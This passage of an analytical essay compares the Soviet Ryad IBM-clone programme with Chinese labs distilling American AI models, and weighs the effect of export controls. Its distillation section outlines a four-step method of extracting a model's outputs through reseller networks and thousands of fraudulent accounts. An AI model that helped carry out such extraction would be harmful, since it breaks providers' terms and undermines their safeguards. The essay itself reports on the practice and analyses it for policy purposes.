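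Users could sometimes get equipment outside IBM's range. Kuzminskiy describes Bulgarian array processors, add-on units that applied the same arithmetic to long lists of numbers. The Soviet space research institute connected ten of them to a single Ryad, for a combined peak of 120 million operations a second. IBM's own mainframes did this kind of work with built-in extensions, so the Bulgarians weren't copying IBM, although their unit resembled another American product.

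The commitment to IBM was also reversible. Levin mentions that in 1983–85 planners considered an alternative line of computers for the following decade. His only explanation for why it came to nothing is that perestroika, Gorbachev's programme of reforms, changed the country's priorities.

### People and factories

Ryad took some experienced people away from Soviet designs. According to Levin, NITsEVT gained momentum only after it joined forces with the Institute of Electronic Machines, whose engineers had worked on the Soviet-designed Strela, M-20 and M-220. Levin also complains that mass production kept displacing work on the fastest Ryads, and that high-performance add-on processors never got a proper industrial base.

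But Goodman found that Ryad used only a fraction of known Soviet capacity for making computers. Much of the rest was secret and went into military, scientific and special-purpose machines. In *История развития системного программного обеспечения в СССР и в мире*, the historian Prokhorov (2026) argues that the clones changed the direction of Soviet systems programming but did not destroy it. He points to the M-10 and M-13, which Mikhail Kartsev designed for missile defence, and to the work of Lebedev's institute. Leese's claim is therefore roughly right for ordinary commercial mainframes, but not for scientific and military computers.

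Soviet plants kept making the BESM-6 into the 1980s. Lebedev's institute developed it into the AS-6 and later into two compatible successors, the Elbrus-1K2 and Elbrus-B. The institute's main project after Lebedev was a different computer, the Elbrus-1, which Vsevolod Burtsev designed to have up to ten processors working together. The CIA found that its architecture resembled that of the B-6700, first delivered by the American firm Burroughs in 1970, though it was not an IBM clone. Prokhorov maintains that the Elbrus family's operating systems and compilers had no equivalent anywhere.

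The CIA estimated that the Soviets had built five to ten Elbrus machines a year since 1979. Cray Research, the leading American supercomputer maker, delivered about seven a year, but its machines differed from the Elbrus in performance. A Soviet brochure gave the Elbrus-1 a speed of 1.5 million operations a second with one processor and 12 million with ten, which the analysts considered optimistic. An informant in 1982 knew of only one Elbrus-1 with more than a single processor. The fastest Ryad of the time, the ES-1065, had a stated speed of 3 million operations a second. Burtsev's next machine, the Elbrus-2, was supposed to exceed 100 million, but a Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that nobody had produced one.

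The lag also grew among the most powerful computers, where the Soviets had not cloned IBM. The BESM-6 of 1967 was slower than the best American machine, Control Data's 6600, which was then only three years old. In 1985 the CIA still saw no Soviet computer in the same class as the Cray-1, which had first been delivered nine years earlier.

Ryad may have taken some money and good engineers from the other projects, but those projects also relied on the same weak suppliers as Ryad. The CIA reported that slow disks were holding back applications on the Elbrus-1 and would do the same to any Ryad faster than the ES-1065. In Japan, NEC kept to a non-IBM architecture, and its best model of 1980 was also among the fastest in the world. The state of a country's industry seems to have mattered more than whether its engineers copied IBM.

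### Other causes of the lag

Kuzminskiy thinks the main problems of Soviet computing were technological, and the history of a memory factory in Yerevan supports him. A Japanese firm built the factory to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires, and handed it over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The factory could produce 120 million bits a year. The Soviets had bought both the equipment and the instructions, but according to the CIA, the factory made fewer than 8 million bits in its first eighteen months, less than a twentieth of its capacity, because Soviet metals were of poor quality. The technology was also becoming obsolete, and the Japanese firm stopped making it the same year it handed over the factory.

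Small production runs made things worse. Western and Japanese companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. American manufacturers told analysts that huge volumes had helped them find the production steps that were ruining chips. Soviet factories had far fewer chances to learn this way.

The other causes on the CIA's list were mostly features of the Soviet system. Central planning was too rigid to cope with frequent design changes, so new products ran short of parts. Secrecy kept institutes from learning about each other's work, so they duplicated it. Managers had little reason to take risks with new technology, and quotas rewarded output over quality. Goodman explains that a computer plant's most important target might be the number of processors it made, with disks and printers coming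 second. A manager who beat the target by too much could expect a higher one the next year.

Customers had little power to complain. Goodman cites a Soviet article about an institute in Uzbekistan that ran its ES-1020 for three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen, in a room without air conditioning. The institute's Bukhara branch had a Minsk-32, a Soviet design, that had stood idle for three years. Bad service evidently affected Soviet designs as well as clones.

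There was also a political obstacle to wide computer use. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, reportedly told an American journalist in 1983 that the country could not make computers widely available. He doubted that it could catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and perhaps a political one. Leese's account of the conversation relies on what the journalist recalled nine years later. The CIA also believed that officials restricted access to computers because they feared losing control of information.

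Several of these causes of the lag also help to explain why the Soviets copied. American companies learned from their customers what to build next. Soviet designers had no such relationship with theirs, and in Goodman's view they had little choice but to wait and see what the West did.

### What Ryad gained

The programme eventually produced more than 15,000 computers. In 1979 Goodman judged that Soviet output of computer hardware was second only to that of American companies. For the first time, disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters were generally available to Soviet users. Publishers, who had once considered 10,000 copies a large printing for a programming textbook, now printed 50,000 to 100,000 copies of books on Ryad.

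Common standards helped other computers too. Levin lists shared formats for punched cards, tapes and disks, and says that programmers for the BESM-6 and the Urals borrowed features from IBM's software. Engineers could connect some Ryad equipment to the BESM-6. By 1984, according to the CIA, the Soviet bloc was using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. This gave users programs that Soviet institutes could hardly have written themselves in the same time.

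Ryad's record on reliability was poor. Kuzminskiy gives an average of 500 hours between failures for the M-222, a Soviet design of 1970. The ES-1066, one of the last large Ryads, reached the same figure in the 1980s. Kuzminskiy's institute bought a used IBM mainframe in the 1990s, and it never failed. The later Ryads were more complicated than the M-222 and, from the ES-1060 on, faster than the BESM-6. He concludes that the country needed both lines, but he doesn't address whether it could have afforded them.

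### The line that was never built

Nobody can know how a family of Soviet-designed mainframes would have done with Ryad's money, factories and political support. The BESM-6 and Elbrus are imperfect comparisons, because they were mainly scientific machines and never had those resources. A new family would have used the same chips and disks as Ryad, so its hardware would probably have been late and unreliable too. It would also have started with very few programs.

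It is harder to know what Soviet engineers would have learned from two decades of designing their own systems. They might have found architectures that made better use of poor components, or built a software industry that did not depend on IBM. They might also have gone back to making a dozen incompatible machines. Production figures and delivery dates for Ryad can't show what would have happened, or confirm Levin's defence that any of the other choices might have turned out badly too.

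## Does the Soviet case fit AI distillation and export controls?

Writing about AI rarely mentions Ryad. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a popular history, describes it as a decision to stop trying to outdo the West and instead clone its best designs, but draws no lesson for AI. People who bring up the Soviet Union in arguments about Chinese AI are usually referring to Soviet chips or CoCom.

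The argument about chips comes mainly from the historian Chris Miller. In his book *Chip War* (2022), a Soviet official orders engineers to copy an American chip exactly. Miller says in Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* that the Soviets succeeded in copying, but that copying left them behind because Silicon Valley moved so fast. He doesn't blame copying alone, since he adds that the Soviets lacked the vast civilian market and worldwide suppliers that American chipmakers had. His example also differs from Ryad because copying a chip requires reproducing its circuit and manufacturing process, whereas Ryad's designers had to match only the features that programs relied on.

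In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman draw on the Cold War but don't discuss Soviet copying. They compare American fears of Chinese AI to the "missile gap", Washington's mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. *The State of Chinese AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, comes closest to the lock-in argument but doesn't mention the Soviets. In November 2024 he sketched a deliberately extreme case in which Chinese labs catch up with any given achievement, but by then the leaders have moved on.

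### How distillation works

Distillation means training an AI model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, through the paid interface that the competitor offers to its customers. Wildeford and Bearman describe the method, which has roughly four steps:

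1. The copier gets access. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, doesn't sell access in China, so Chinese labs go through resellers that run thousands of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copier's requests with those of ordinary customers.
2. The copier sends the teacher large numbers of questions and tasks, chosen to cover the skills it wants.
3. It stores the answers, along with any reasoning that the teacher writes out. It can also have the teacher rank answers or clean up existing training data.
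4. It trains the student on this collection. Training adjusts the student's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer to the same question.

The copier never receives the teacher model's weights, the chips that trained it or the methods its developers used. It usually doesn't see the probabilities the teacher assigned to words it did not output, which distillation in the strict sense uses. The copier also needs a capable student model to start with, and the processing power to train and run it.

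### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, generated about 150,000, or 1 per cent. OpenAI reported at about the same time that Chinese groups had tried to recreate its whole training process using ChatGPT.

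In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a campaign larger than the other three combined (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

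The Chinese newspaper Global Times published a reply to the Alibaba accusation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). It quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He says the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate method, but it objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

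These figures count requests to Claude, and nobody has shown how much those requests improved the Chinese models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a partial comparison. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. ByteDance is still among China's leading developers, but it is also much richer than DeepSeek or Moonshot, so its success doesn't show that they could have succeeded without distillation.

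### How much distillation helps

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company with less compute can make up for it by inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, or distilling their models. But each of these narrows the leaders' lead only if it helps the company with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

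Epoch AI doubts that followers catch up by inventing their own methods, because the leaders can pay for the best researchers and run more experiments, and some methods work better with more compute. Reproducing other people's methods is often quick. A small academic team nearly matched AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy too, especially from Chinese labs that publish their work. A follower also has to train its own model after working out the method, which might take three months, and the leaders keep advancing during that time.

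Distillation favours the follower more clearly. Epoch AI estimates that it can reduce the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, though probably not tenfold. For example, if the leader has ten times the follower's compute and distillation cuts the follower's compute needs to a third, the effective gap shrinks to a little over three to one.

The evidence for this estimate is weak, as Epoch AI admits. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but its developers used other techniques besides distillation. Distillation works less well when the student, the model being trained, is small. DeepSeek's R1 model solved 79.8 per cent of problems from a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) solved 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9 per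 cent. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in general use. To reason well on many kinds of task, a model usually has to learn by trial and error, which the copier must organise and pay for itself.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reached a similar conclusion in his testimony to a congressional committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). He calls the distillation campaigns serious but says they do not fully explain Chinese progress, and he points to published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it, and cites Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating AI agents as a capability developed at home. Wildeford and Bearman favour sanctions against the companies involved, but they also accept that Chinese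 labs make real advances and that how much distillation contributes is disputed.

### The size of the gap

The best Chinese models are now months behind the American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in cybersecurity was larger, at six to seven months. Another Epoch AI analysis, *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*, puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months.

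The Soviet lag of seven to eight years was 12 to 32 times as long as the AI lag of three to seven months. But IBM's generations also lasted much longer than those of AI models. IBM had already replaced the System/360 with the System/370 by the time the first Ryads appeared, so Ryad was a little over one generation behind. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had GPT-6 about a year later, so a lag of three to seven months is between a quarter and a little over half of a generation. Measured in generations, the Soviet lag was perhaps two to five times as long as the AI lag.

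The short AI lag may also understate how far behind Chinese labs are. Like the CIA's basic figure for Ryad, it doesn't account for quantity. Chinese labs have less compute for both training and serving customers, and test scores may overstate how good distilled models are. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released.

Gwern's prediction has held up fairly well so far. The best models are still American, and Chinese labs are still following them. But he also suggested that catching up might get harder with each increase in scale, and the gap in released models has not obviously widened. Epoch AI thinks this gap has stayed roughly constant because the gap in compute has too. Epoch doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years and sees some reasons it could widen. It also quotes the head of Zhipu, Tang Jie, as saying the real gap may already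 be widening.

### Ryad and distillation compared

| | Ryad | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier takes | IBM's instruction set, data formats and operating systems | The teacher's answers, and some of its skills with them |
| What it must still make | Circuits, microprograms, disks and the factories for them | A base model, further training, and a supply of compute |
| Time needed | Seven to eight years behind IBM | Months, including a new training run |
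| Commitment to the leader's design | Strong, because customers' programs depend on it | Weak, because the student can have a different design |
| Original work alongside | Elbrus computers, Bulgarian array processors | New model designs and ways of saving compute |

Engineers could learn only so much by taking an IBM computer apart, which is why documents helped Ryad more than captured hardware did. An AI model's answers are more useful to a lab trying to copy it, because the lab can train its own model on them and ask for more of exactly the kind it needs. The lab doesn't have to build a factory to do this, but it does need access to enough compute.

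The student model also depends little on the teacher's design, because it only has to produce good answers. Ryad's builders had to wait for IBM's version of virtual memory because IBM's operating systems would not have run on a version they designed themselves. DeepSeek has developed its own version of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, to process long texts with less computation. Chan notes that another Chinese lab, Z.ai, has adopted it. A lab can also change teachers, or mix the answers of several, without breaking its customers' software.

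In one respect, the lock-in argument fits distillation better than Ryad. RCA could start building compatible machines from IBM's published manual before the first System/360 appeared, but nobody can distil a model before getting access to it. An American company can delay that access by keeping its best model to itself or to selected customers. It would lose sales, but it could lengthen the copier's lag.

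Distillation might also draw effort away from original work. An article in Gradient Flow says that Chinese labs rely on it too heavily instead of investing in their own supply of training data, and that this limits how capable their models can become. This is plausible for a lab that does little besides distillation, but it fits less well with the amount of original research that Chinese labs publish.

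### Nvidia's software as a closer parallel

Ryad has a closer counterpart in AI hardware. Most developers write programs for chips from the American company Nvidia, using Nvidia's CUDA software. A customer who switches to another make of chip may have to rewrite and retest a lot of code, much as a customer who left IBM would have lost the use of IBM's programs.

The Chinese company Huawei is trying to make it easier for developers to switch to its chips. Chan describes its Ascend 950PR chip as a notable shift towards compatibility with CUDA, which helps Chinese developers switch. According to an analysis in Just Security, Huawei is also investing in technology to make CUDA work on non-Nvidia chips, and the obstacles to switching are significant but surmountable. The alternative is to build separate software, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds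 that the software for Chinese chips is unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Soviet planners faced much the same choice in 1967, and chose compatibility because they had so little software of their own.

As with Ryad, compatibility doesn't supply the components. American-led controls keep Chinese factories from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The factories instead use older machines and expose each chip several times. Chan says this severely reduces the share of usable chips and raises their cost. Huawei still expected to make 750,000 of the new chips in 2026.

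The Soviet parallel is limited because Huawei has not committed to copying all of Nvidia's architecture, and DeepSeek has begun adapting its own software to run on Chinese chips. If enough developers do the same, Huawei will have less reason to follow Nvidia's changes. Ryad's builders never had customers who could write a substitute for IBM's operating system.

### What the Soviet case suggests about export controls

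American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China date mainly from October 2022. Both supporters and critics of the policy can find support in CoCom's record, partly because nobody can say precisely how well CoCom worked. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, judge that it worked for all practical purposes, although they also show how badly its members enforced it. In the same debate, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the *Texas National Security Review*, cites Miller's *Chip War* for the claim that copying condemned the Soviet Union to backwardness.

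The same study contains evidence against that claim. The Pentagon used documents from a Soviet source to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The Pentagon had reason to stress the damage because it wanted tighter controls, but its estimate of 4–6 years matches the CIA's separate estimate for microprocessors in 1984. If the lead did halve while Soviet engineers were copying, copying can't have been what kept them so far behind.

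*Hard Then, Harder Now* mostly blames the Soviet economy. The Soviets got much of the technology they wanted, and by the early 1980s had about a thousand KGB officers working to acquire it, but they had trouble spreading it to their factories. For example, Galeev and Sastry found in the archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee were all trying to get the same IBM computer.

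Tova Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) agree about the economy in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a paper for the Hoover History Lab. They point out that Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, yet the gap didn't close under either policy. This is weak evidence that controls made no difference, since computers stayed on CoCom's list throughout and IBM could never openly help with Ryad. They favour a short list of sensitive technologies that allies agree on and governments keep up to date, because long lists are hard to enforce.

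China is much better at using foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes from this that controls may be strengthening China by forcing its companies to innovate. But a country that absorbs technology well would also gain more from buying it freely. One expert quoted in the study says that a Chinese company might need 3,000 of the weaker Nvidia chips made for export to do the work of 1,000 unrestricted ones. Chinese companies can cope with needing more chips, but it still puts them at a disadvantage.

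Controls on finished chips are also easier to evade than controls on the means of making them. AI chips are small enough to smuggle by the thousand in boxes, and Chinese companies have rented others through foreign cloud services. Lithography machines are very large, and using them well takes years of experience. Ryad's history supports this distinction. Soviet engineers matched the Texas Instruments chips pin for pin but couldn't match the manufacturing, and the memory factory in Yerevan failed even though it had the Japanese equipment and instructions.

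The controls do seem to be affecting chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire compares the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei and finds that Huawei is falling further behind. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says that the restrictions keep China's total AI computing power well below America's, and that smuggling, foreign cloud services and distillation only partly make up for the gap. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also treats distillation as one way Chinese labs are trying to overcome the restrictions.

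Controls can also push a country to build its own industry. Chan thinks they have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, while before 2023 Nvidia alone held 90 per cent or more. The Soviet Union also built its own industry, and its computers stayed years behind. But China has advantages the Soviet Union lacked, including competitive private companies, large export markets and engineers recruited from the leading foreign chipmakers.

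The United States also finds it harder to get its allies to cooperate on export controls than it did in the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that CoCom members quarrelled and broke the rules even though the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of their trade. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Lewis, in *H200*, warns that controls can also hurt the country that imposes them. After the Soviets used imported machine tools to make quieter submarine propellers, the United States tightened its rules on such exports, and he says this drove American toolmakers out of business.
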